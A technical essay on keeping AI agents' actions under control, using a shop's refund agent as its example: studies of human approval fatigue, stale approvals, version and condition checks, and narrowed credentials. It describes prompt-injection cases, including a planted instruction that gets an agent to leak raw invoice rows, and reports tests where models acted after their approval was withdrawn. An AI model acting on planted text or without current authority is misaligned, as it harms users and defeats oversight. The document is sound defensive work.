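In two independent experiments, people caught many more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, or about 68% excluding a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people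 were happy to allow.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

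| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts appear to help, and most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of reorganizing the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last two prompts differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, 7 of 30 unsafe requests were approved under each of these two prompts.

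Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's study. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. In particular, bad requests were common in both smaller experiments, so participants had reason to expect them. Reviewing was also their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers were writing software and the prompts interrupted them. Real approvals are probably more like those in Anthropic's study, with rare dangers and an approver who has other work to do.

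Field data also suggests that people become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. They approved fewer human-written changes over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents had improved. However, the reviewers may have correctly learned which changes to trust, and an approval rate alone can't show how many errors they missed.

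Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or had seen worrying practices, compared with 43% among the others. These figures are self-reported, and approving a harmless action quickly isn't necessarily a mistake.

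### Fewer, larger approvals

Systems should probably ask people for approval less often and give them more information each time. Users seem to read plans more critically than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

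The evidence that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts is weak. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 harmless actions by itself and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the user. These users blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by users who had to decide on all 18 actions.

A third group wrote rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were shown. This shows that "ask" is a weak safeguard when people could have chosen "never", but it doesn't prove that writing the rules made them more lenient, because their rules determined which actions they saw. Every action in the private-data category was overreach, but only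 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for it.

Eighteen prompts in one session may also be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50, so there is a stronger case for cutting hundreds of prompts to ten than for cutting 18 to ten.

Approving more at once has its own problems. The code reviews in *Habituation at the Gate* were already large and showed every change, yet approval rates still rose. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large changes across several files difficult to review. A plan can also be too vague to limit what the agent does. If a supervisor approves "refund today's damaged orders", the agent still has to choose the orders, amounts and cards, and the approval can't cover exact values that don't exist yet.

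A batch avoids this last problem if the values are already filled in. The shop's agent could collect the day's larger refunds and show the supervisor a list at 4 p.m., with the order, amount paid, proposed refund and card on each line. The supervisor would approve the list once, and any later change to a line would void that line's approval. But customers would wait longer, and one bad refund would be easier to miss among several good ones. With at most four such refunds a day, the shop gains little from batching and should probably show them one at a time. A company with 400 a day would have a harder choice, and might do better to raise the threshold so that people review only the refunds that justify their attention.

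A company can test how well its approvers catch bad requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, assigning reviewers with the right expertise, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. A shop whose supervisor approves refunds could add a fake refund to a stranger's card once a week and count how many the supervisor rejects. At that rate, it would take months to distinguish a supervisor who catches 80% from one who catches 60%, but a supervisor who approves the first five fakes needs a better approval screen or fewer requests right away.

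## When must the system look at the state again before acting?

The supervisor's approval ties order B's refund to an exact amount and card, but the order can change while the request waits. Suppose the agent looks up order B at 10:00 and finds that the customer paid $350 and has received no refund. At 10:10, a colleague refunds $100 for a missing part. At 10:20, the supervisor approves the agent's request from a screen that still shows the 10:00 figures. The $350 refund runs a minute later, bringing the customer's total refunds to $450 on a $350 order.

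All the checks described so far can pass here. The refund is below the $500 maximum, it keeps the agent within its daily limit, and the call matches the approval exactly. Evaluating the call again after the approval doesn't help if the decision point uses the same old copy of the order. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) error, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) calls the result *stale authorization*, or *stale approval* if the outdated decision came from a person. Shajari points out that the authorization for one action can go stale while the agent's general authority stays the same.

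The remedy is a freshness check, made as late as possible, that the facts behind an action still hold.

### Why agents widen the gap

Ordinary software has this gap too, but it often lasts only milliseconds. It is longer for an agent, which has to read the result of a lookup and generate its next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent calls by an agent running GPT-4o. Waiting for approval can stretch the gap to hours. During that time, the lookup result in the model's input doesn't update if the order changes.

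An agent's own actions can also make its facts stale. If it proposes two partial refunds of $200 on order B in one message, each is within the $350 the customer paid, but together they come to $400. In Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), five models each put two changes to a support ticket into one message, and both changes were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, but LangChain's normal code still applied the second.

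Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench (August 2025), tries to measure how often agents' tasks contain such gaps. It consists of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and don't involve prompt injection. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of them by hand as having a possible gap, meaning one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They didn't stage any attacks, so the count doesn't show how often these gaps cause failures.

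They also tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor recognized 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one tool cut the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It probably includes only the sequences that the monitor recognized, since 14% of 56 tasks is about 8, which is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement is about three tasks.

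Fusing the calls is the most useful of the three because a shorter gap makes an accidental collision less likely. But another program can still act within 0.07 seconds unless the service carries out both steps as a single operation. Fusing also can't help with order B, where a person has to make a decision after the lookup and before the refund.

### Three ways to demand fresh state

The simplest rule sets a maximum age. AWS has a "data freshness" pattern for Dogwood, which permits an action only if another call succeeded within the last five minutes. AWS's example uses banking tools. If the shop's lookup tool returned the amount still refundable, the condition for a full refund could be:

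```
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___look_up_order"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.order:      context.input.order,
      output.refundable: context.input.amount
    }
};
```

The gateway refuses the refund at 10:21 because the 10:00 lookup is too old. The agent looks up order B again and finds $250 refundable, which no longer matches the proposed $350. The rule works here, but it would have failed if the agent had looked up the order at 10:08 and sent the refund at 10:12, two minutes after the colleague's refund.

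A newer lookup doesn't cancel an older one under this rule either. If the agent looked up the order at 10:08 and again at 10:11, the older result would still satisfy the condition at 10:12. AWS's "continuous precondition" pattern can fix this by also requiring that no invalidating event has happened since the confirmation. The shop could treat any newer lookup of the same order as such an event. However, Dogwood records only the calls in one session, so a refund that a colleague makes in the shop's back office never appears in its history.

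A version check prevents that refund. The order system gives each order a version number and raises it with every change. The agent's software sends back the number it read, and the order system refuses the write if the number has changed. Web services can do this with a version tag, called an ETag, which the client returns in an If-Match header. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, part of an interface standard for Welsh public health services, gives the full rule: the server processes the request if the tags match, returns error 412 if they don't, and returns error 428 if the client sent no tag. Error 428 stops clients from avoiding the check by leaving out the tag.

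This mechanism is much older than AI agents. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe it as a protection against "lost updates", in which one client overwrites another's work. Salesforce's *OCAPI Optimistic Locking* describes a related check built into its system for online shops, which rejects conflicting changes to the same data with error 409. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, keeps a number called resourceVersion for each object and rejects an update that carries an old one, as support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side* explains. Kubernetes generally writes to one object at a time and has no transactions across several objects, so an unchanged version doesn't show that related objects are unchanged.

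The shop should test that its order system enforces the If-Match header by deliberately sending an outdated tag, which would take about a minute. The HTTP standard requires a server to evaluate If-Match before it performs a request. But Strauss notes in a mailing-list discussion with Thomson (2025) that a server may ignore the header for any resource it doesn't tag.

A version check fails after any change, even an irrelevant one. Suppose the colleague only adds a delivery note to order B, "leave parcel with neighbour". The version goes from 7 to 8, and the order system rejects the refund, although the customer can still get $350 back. If the approval is tied to version 7, the supervisor has to approve the same refund again.

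*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with its own refund example. An agent proposes to refund £80 under a limit of £100. The refund can still go ahead if the customer's name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues a refund first. All four changes are *version conflicts*, but only the last two are also *decision conflicts*, which invalidate the reason for acting. The paper's system rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. It produced the outcome the developer expected in all 210,000 test runs, across 15 kinds of change. This shows that the system follows its stated conditions, but not that a developer would think of all the right ones.

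The third kind of freshness check tests the condition itself, inside the write. For order B, the shop could use one database statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 350
WHERE id = 'B'
  AND paid - refunded >= 350
  AND disputed = false;
```

If the statement changes one row, the shop has set aside the money and can send the refund to the payment provider. If it changes no rows, the refund must not run. After the colleague's $100 refund, only $250 remains, so the condition fails. The delivery note doesn't affect the condition. The test and the write are one operation, so no other refund can come between them. If someone else is changing the same row at the same time, the database finishes one change before it tests the condition for the other.

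The three checks respond differently to the same events:

| What happens after the agent's last lookup | Five-minute limit | Version check | Condition in the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague adds a delivery note, and the refund runs two minutes later | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| A colleague refunds $100, and the refund runs two minutes later | Allows, wrongly | Blocks | Blocks |
| Nothing changes for 20 minutes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
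| The fraud team adds the customer to a separate list | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly, unless the condition covers the list |

### How many harmless changes each check blocks

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, used a test system called ShiftGuard to compare these approaches. A later revision of the paper added tests on the PostgreSQL database. ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. For each operation, it pairs a change that makes the action unsafe with a similar change that doesn't. For example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to release it. Before the release, either an audit entry updates the snapshot's record or a new validation fails. Both raise the version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation should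 stop the release.

In the main PostgreSQL test, a script always proposed the right action for the state it had read, and another program made its change at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write. Each method went through 3,520 trials:

| Method | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
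| Check first, then write as a separate step | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the condition still holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking the state and then writing in a separate step was as unsafe as not checking at all. Either way, all 1,600 dangerous changes (45.5% of 3,520) led to an unsafe write. This result depends on when the changes happen. When they came at random moments, with 16 programs writing at once and agents pausing 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, up to 66.0% of attempts to write without a check were unsafe. A separate check just before the write reduced this to at most 0.2%. A late check therefore removes most of the accidental risk even if it isn't atomic, but it offers little protection against someone who can choose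 when to make a change.

The 80% false-alarm rate also reflects how Zheng and colleagues built the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 were to the same record, and the version check blocked all of them. It blocked none of the other 320, which were elsewhere. A shop whose staff rarely edit an order during a refund would see far fewer false alarms.

The safe-completion rates include about 700 trials in which the check stopped the agent but the other program had already produced a valid result, such as a restarted job. All three successful checks get credit for such trials. Without that credit, they would rank in the same order but score about 54.5%, 18.2% and 9.1%.

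The 3,456 AI-written proposals came from three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Zheng and colleagues froze the proposals and ran each one through every check, so the differences in results didn't come from what the models wrote. The checks ranked in the same order as before, with safe completion at 73.3% for the condition check, 41.7% for the version check and 34.1% for the check on the whole system.

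This replay also showed that a version check can fail when the model supplies the version number in its tool call. With that method, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the surrounding software recorded the number at the time of the read. Most of the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which in 43.7% of its proposals wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If it wrote 18 instead of 17, and a dangerous change then raised the version to 18, the numbers would match and the write would go through. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but the shop doesn't need to depend on that, because its enforcement point can keep the number from the lookup and attach it to the refund without the model handling it.

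The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the state. When they were given the current state instead, the rate fell to 26.6%. Also describing the block as a failed condition reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. For order B, "refused: only $250 is still refundable" is therefore a much better response than "conflict". The system must still run the check on every retry.

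### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check is only as good as its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that they had deliberately left out of the declared conditions, and all five got past the condition check in every trial:

- Another job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The approval for a new role had expired.
- Someone had already released a newer snapshot.
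- Another replacement of the same password or key was in progress.
- The quota for extra computing capacity had run out.

The version check stopped three of these, although nobody had written a rule for them, because the changes affected the record the agent was about to write. The main argument for version checks is that they block a write after any change to the record, much as default deny blocks any unlisted action, so a forgotten condition usually causes an unnecessary retry instead of a bad write. No check caught the new use of the file or the exhausted quota, because that information was in other tables.

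I would not infer from this that one check should always replace the other.

The condition check suits refunds better because the conditions are few and staff edit orders all day, which would trigger false alarms from the version check. Deleting a storage volume is rarer and harder to undo, and few people could list everything that might make it unsafe. For deletions, the version check's false alarms are acceptable, and the shop can use both checks together.

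A missing condition can be harder to add when the fact it tests is in another table. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the file deletion by adding a test that no job was using the file. This worked when the job had registered its use before the deletion started. When the registration and deletion overlapped, the database could test an earlier snapshot of the other table, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. The repair succeeded only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the shop, a test against the fraud team's list would likewise work only if the software that updates the list also had to lock a shared record first.

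### Recheck the order or reserve the money?

Checking just before the action runs can waste an approval. If the supervisor agrees to refund $350 and the condition then fails because of the colleague's $100, someone has to start again. The system can instead keep the relevant facts from changing while the supervisor decides.

Peng compares the two approaches in MasuGate, a system that links policy decisions to the writes that depend on them. It is designed so that actions running at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another, with the policy evaluated immediately before each.

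Two actions conflict if one writes a fact that the policy reads when deciding on the other. The colleague's refund conflicts with the agent's because it changes the amount still refundable, but the delivery note doesn't, because no refund rule reads it.

In Peng's approval test, some transfers waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budgets. Rechecking at the end prevented bad transfers but invalidated 100% of the waiting approvals. Holding or reserving the budget in advance invalidated none. A shop would lose far fewer approvals to rechecking, because in the test a competing transfer always reached the budget first. The tests used scripts, not an AI model.

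Reserving is better for the agent's daily total, as with the budget races described earlier, but less attractive for the order itself. If the agent's proposal reserved all $350 of order B at 10:00, the order system would refuse the colleague's $100 refund at 10:10, even though the colleague may have just spoken to the customer and nobody has approved the agent's proposal yet. It seems better to let the colleague's refund go through and then ask the supervisor about the remaining $250.

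Either approach works only if every relevant change goes through the same controls. Peng excludes direct database edits and administrators' scripts from MasuGate's guarantee. In a scripted purchasing test, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit protected its own daily cost budget in every run, but an average of 12.6 of its 71.6 completed purchases relied on outdated facts, because team budgets and stock were in a separate database that it did not control. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all valid.

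### When someone withdraws the approval

Suppose the supervisor approves order B's refund at 10:20, then hears from the fraud team and withdraws the approval 30 seconds later. The order hasn't changed, so its version still matches and $350 is still refundable. A refund at 10:21 would pass both checks.

Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval step and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside state. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product executed. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so the advisories show that the problem occurs in deployed software but not how common it is.

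The proposed remedy, *commit-time authorization*, requires at least one complete and current justification when the action takes effect. The approval must still be valid, the facts behind it must still hold, any earlier steps must be complete, the request must match exactly, and the agent must still be allowed to use that route. All of this evidence must belong to the same approval.

That last requirement prevents a subtle mistake. Suppose one supervisor approves the refund at version 7 of order B. The order changes to version 8, and a second supervisor approves the refund at that version but then withdraws that approval. Software that checks each fact separately would find a valid approval (the first supervisor's) and an approval for the current version (the second's), even though no valid approval covers the current version.

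Telling the agent about a change helps, but not reliably. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority, out of 36 runs unless stated otherwise:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
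|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because they exclude runs in which Anthropic's service refused a request. Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, rereading the record would have revealed it, and GPT still went ahead in 8 of those and Sonnet in 9. Newer models may reread more often. But even a model that always rereads can't detect a withdrawal that arrives after its last read, so the service that carries out the action has to check.

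That is easy if the shop keeps approvals and orders in one database. A single transaction can mark the approval as used, if it is still valid, and add the refund to the order, if enough money remains. If either condition fails, the database undoes both changes.

Rechecking the state before acting is harder when approvals are stored in a separate product. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a ticket service. An If-Match check on the ticket let the write through whenever only the approval had changed. Reading both services again before writing caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn after the second read.

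The arrangement that stopped both problems used a short-lived reservation. The approval service checks the approval and issues a token for one exact action on one version of the ticket. The ticket service accepts the token once and marks it as used in the same step as the write. If the token is valid for τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the token.

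A withdrawal has no effect while a token is valid, so the token's lifetime must be short, but if it is too short, legitimate actions fail. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no action finished within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% of actions on separate records finished within one second. For order B, a ten-second token would be more than long enough, but the supervisor would have to accept that a withdrawal might take up to ten seconds to take effect.

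### Which facts need a fresh check

A policy should require a fresh check of any fact that someone else can change during the wait and that would change the decision. For order B, these are:

| Fact | Who can change it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount still refundable | Colleagues and other agents | Condition in the write |
| The agent's total for the day | The agent's other refunds | Reservation |
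| Approval still valid | The supervisor | Same transaction as the write, or a short-lived token |
| Refund limits and the stop switch | The shop's managers | New evaluation immediately before the refund |
| No dispute at the card company | The customer | Recent lookup |

The original payment doesn't need to be checked again, because the customer paid $350 whatever happens later. The system that owns each fact should supply the evidence for it, and the agent should at most pass along a reference number. Copies held by ordinary software should be treated with the same suspicion as copies held by the agent. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a condition check that read permissions from an outdated cache missed every withdrawn permission.

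The dispute is the difficult case because the card company's records are outside the shop's database. A customer can open a dispute just after the shop's lookup, and no transaction in the shop's database can prevent that. Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of gap by putting the authorization in a separate system. Unsafe writes reached 9.1% when the authorization was always withdrawn between the check and the write, but at most 0.5% when changes came at random times. The shop can do the lookup as late as possible and accept the remaining risk, or hold back refunds where a mistake would be too serious.

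The shop can set aside $350 in its own database, but the payment provider moves the money in a separate system, and the two systems can't share a transaction. Peng recommends a reservation here too, as for the daily total, with a unique identifier on each request, but leaves designing and testing this procedure to future work. If the provider refuses any refund larger than what remains on the payment, the shop should rely on that as the final check, because it applies to every refund request the provider receives.

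After the refund request is sent, the shop may no longer be able to stop it. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted, and that only coordination with the service that executes the request can prevent the effect. If the supervisor withdraws the approval then, the shop has to ask the provider to cancel the refund. Until the provider answers, the shop should record the refund as possibly paid and count its $350 in every later decision.

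## How is the agent's credential narrowed to the permitted action?

The checks described so far constrain the agent only if it has no other way to run a refund. If it holds a key that works for any refund, it can bypass the enforcement point by sending a request straight to the refund service. The agent at PocketOS found a similarly broad token in a file. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, a proposal for checking agents' actions as they happen, warns that an agent on a long task collects tokens for many services. Unless something checks each action, planted text can get the agent to use any of them.

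A credential restriction closes this route by providing a key or token that works only for the permitted action. Credentials differ in how much they open:

| Credential | What it opens | Typical lifetime | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Any refund, and often other operations | Until someone revokes it | Refund any amount to any card |
| Scoped token | Any refund | An hour | The same, until the hour is up |
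| Single-action token | $180 on order A, to the original card | A minute | Trigger the refund the shop has already permitted |

### Putting the amount and the card in the token

Many web services issue tokens through OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving software limited access to an account. A program gets an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the service. A scope, which is a short label such as "refunds", usually limits what the token allows. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, explains that scopes are enough for reading a profile but can't express a request to transfer €45 to one particular merchant. The standard adds a field called `authorization_details` that can carry the amount and the payee.

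For order A, the contents of the token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464860,
  "jti": "7041",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of a public key)" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://shop.example/refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "order": "A",
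    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "180.00" },
    "destination": "card_71"
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's authorization server issued the token |
| `sub` | The token is for the support agent |
| `aud` | Only the refund service should accept it |
| `iat`, `exp` | It is valid for 60 seconds (both times count seconds since the start of 1970) |
| `jti` | A unique number, so that the service can recognize a second use |
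| `cnf` | Only the owner of the matching private key may use the token |
| `type`, `actions` | It covers issuing a refund and nothing else |
| `order`, `amount`, `destination` | It covers $180 on order A, to the card that paid for it |

The authorization server signs the token, so changing $180 to $500 would invalidate the signature. The refund service still has to check that the order, amount and card in the request match those in the token. If it checks only the signature, the token permits as much as a scope would. The service also has to mark number 7041 as used in the same step as the refund, so that a duplicate request fails.

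The model doesn't have to supply the card. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow the authorization server to fill in details missing from the request. In one of their examples, a program requests access to a medical record without knowing its number, and the user picks the record. The shop's server could similarly take `card_71` from the payment record, so a stranger's card named in a delivery note would never reach the token.

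The standard requires the server to refuse a request with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field, so misspelling "amount" produces an error instead of a token without a limit. A token covers every combination of the values listed in an entry, which can permit more than the entry's author intended. If a shop wants an agent only to read orders and create refunds, it needs two separate entries. A single entry listing the actions "read" and "create" and the data types "orders" and "refunds" would also let the agent create orders.

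### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

A system can obtain the single-action token through *token exchange*, another OAuth extension (RFC 8693), which lets a program trade a token it holds for a different one. The shop's enforcement point could hold a token that covers all refunds up to $200. Once the decision point permits the refund for order A, the enforcement point sends that token and the refund details to the authorization server. The server checks that the broad token covers this refund and returns a token for that refund only.

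The exchange doesn't cancel the broad token, so the enforcement point should keep it. An agent that held this token could use it directly or exchange it for one that permits a different refund.

The server also has to check whether the new token is narrower. RFC 9396 has no standard way to compare two requests, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. For example, "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. So the shop would have to program the rule that $180 on order A falls within "refunds up to $200".

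Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid the extra request. A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the server. The refund service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and computes a code from them with a keyed hash function, HMAC. Each new caveat goes through the same function, with the previous code as the key:

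*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = A")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount = 180.00")

The enforcement point gives the agent the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. To remove the amount caveat, the agent would need *s*₁, which it can't feasibly compute from *s*₂. The refund service knows *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request meets every caveat. Adding "amount = 500.00" wouldn't help the agent, because no request could satisfy both amounts.

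However, a caveat restricts only the recipient of the narrowed macaroon, because whoever added the caveat still has the original. If the agent narrowed its own macaroon before each refund, anyone who could control the agent could still use the broader one.

### Tokens that only their holder can use

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. If the token for order A ended up in a log file, anyone who could read the log within the minute could use it. Two OAuth extensions prevent this. One ties the token to the certificate the client uses to identify itself when it connects (RFC 8705). The other, DPoP (RFC 9449), requires the client to sign each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token's `cnf` field.

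Binding a token to a private key with DPoP protects against theft of the token but not against misuse by its legitimate holder. If an agent has both the token and the key, planted text can persuade it to sign a harmful request, and the signature will be valid. The signature also covers the web address and the type of request but not the amount in its body, so the refund service still needs the amount from the token. It is safer to keep the private key in the enforcement point, where the agent can't read it.

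### A grant that works once

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify the whole path from a proposed action to its execution. They work at Havenlon, the company behind the earlier proposal to check that every required policy has arrived. For order A, the path would have five steps:

1. Software puts the refund into *canonical form*, with every value filled in and a fixed order and format for the fields. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes.
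2. An evaluator judges the refund against the shop's policies, the customer's payment record and any other required evidence.
3. If the answer is "allow", software records it along with the hash, the policy versions, the evidence and a validity period. This record gives nobody permission to act.
4. An issuer checks the record and creates an *execution grant* for this one refund, in the state "issued".
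5. The component in front of the refund service redeems the grant. It checks the hash, the policy versions and the current conditions, then changes the state to "consumed" and makes the refund as a single step.

In the worked example, a company's treasury may send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to one approved recipient. The agent proposes sending 7,500 USDC. Changing the recipient afterwards changes the hash, so the grant no longer works. A grant can also expire or be revoked, and it cannot return to "issued" from any of its three final states.

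The grant's policy version must exactly match the current one. If a manager raises the agent's limit from $200 to $250 just after the shop issues order A's grant, the grant stops working, even though both versions permit the $180 refund. The shop must then judge the refund again, which takes little time and avoids having to prove that the change was harmless.

A similar rule for context requires the facts used in the decision to be identical when the component redeems the grant. This could cause more trouble. If those facts include the agent's total for the day, every refund the agent makes changes that total and cancels all its other outstanding grants. The shop would do better to keep the total in a separate ledger with reservations, as described earlier.

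The requirement to redeem the grant and make the refund in one step is also hard to meet, because the shop's database and the payment provider can't share a transaction. The specification requires a refusal if the two changes can't happen as one. Under a strict reading, card refunds are possible only if the provider redeems the grant itself.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules with a small program that kept grants in memory. In 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, a redemption competed with a revocation, and no action ran after a revocation. The program also gave the expected answer in all 34 decision tests and all 15 tests of altered or expired grants. These results show the rules are consistent enough to program, but the tests covered only one kind of transfer, and Wu and colleagues report no performance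 figures. They concede that an agent that holds a separate credential could bypass the grant.

### A simpler permit

Saha's Agent Action Decision Protocol uses a much simpler permit, a number returned by the decision point. In the current draft, any holder of that number can act on it. The draft therefore requires an encrypted connection on which the decision point and the enforcement point verify each other's identity. It also recommends tying each permit to the enforcement point that received it, but the enforcement points included with the reference implementation don't do this yet.

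This is reasonable within one company, where the draft assumes that the enforcement point performs the same action it submitted for a decision. It isn't enough if the permit passes through another company's gateway or is stored before use. For those cases, Saha plans a permit signed by the decision point, with a hash of the exact action, an expiry time and the identity of the enforcement point that may use it. That would be close to an execution grant. A sample response in *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* already includes a hash of the parameters and expires ten seconds after the request.

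With either version of Saha's permit, the enforcement point still needs a key that the payment provider accepts, because the draft forbids sending the permit number to an outside service as a credential. The permit controls when the enforcement point may use that key.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

Another approach is to give the agent no credential. The agent's tool call for order A contains the order, the amount and the card, but no key. A gateway outside the agent's reach holds the payment provider's key. Once the decision point permits the refund, the gateway adds the key to the request, sends the request to the provider, and returns only the result to the agent.

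If the agent never holds the key, planted text can't make the agent reveal it. This arrangement also works with existing services, because the provider receives an ordinary request with an ordinary key. It is probably the best place to start for a small shop with one payment provider.

The gateway should send each key only to a fixed web address. If the agent could choose the address, planted text could direct a request to an attacker's server, and the gateway would attach the key. The gateway should also remove any credentials that a service repeats in its response. It is an attractive target because anyone who takes control of it gets the full key. If a refund service instead required single-action tokens issued by a separate server, it would still refuse a $5,000 request from a compromised gateway.

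### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies several of these ideas to agents that shop for people. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that standardization will continue there.

A *mandate* in AP2 is a signed permission to buy or pay. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase directly. If the user is absent, they approve an *open mandate* in advance, which sets limits and contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a *closed mandate* that specifies the exact merchant, amount and payment method, and includes a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.

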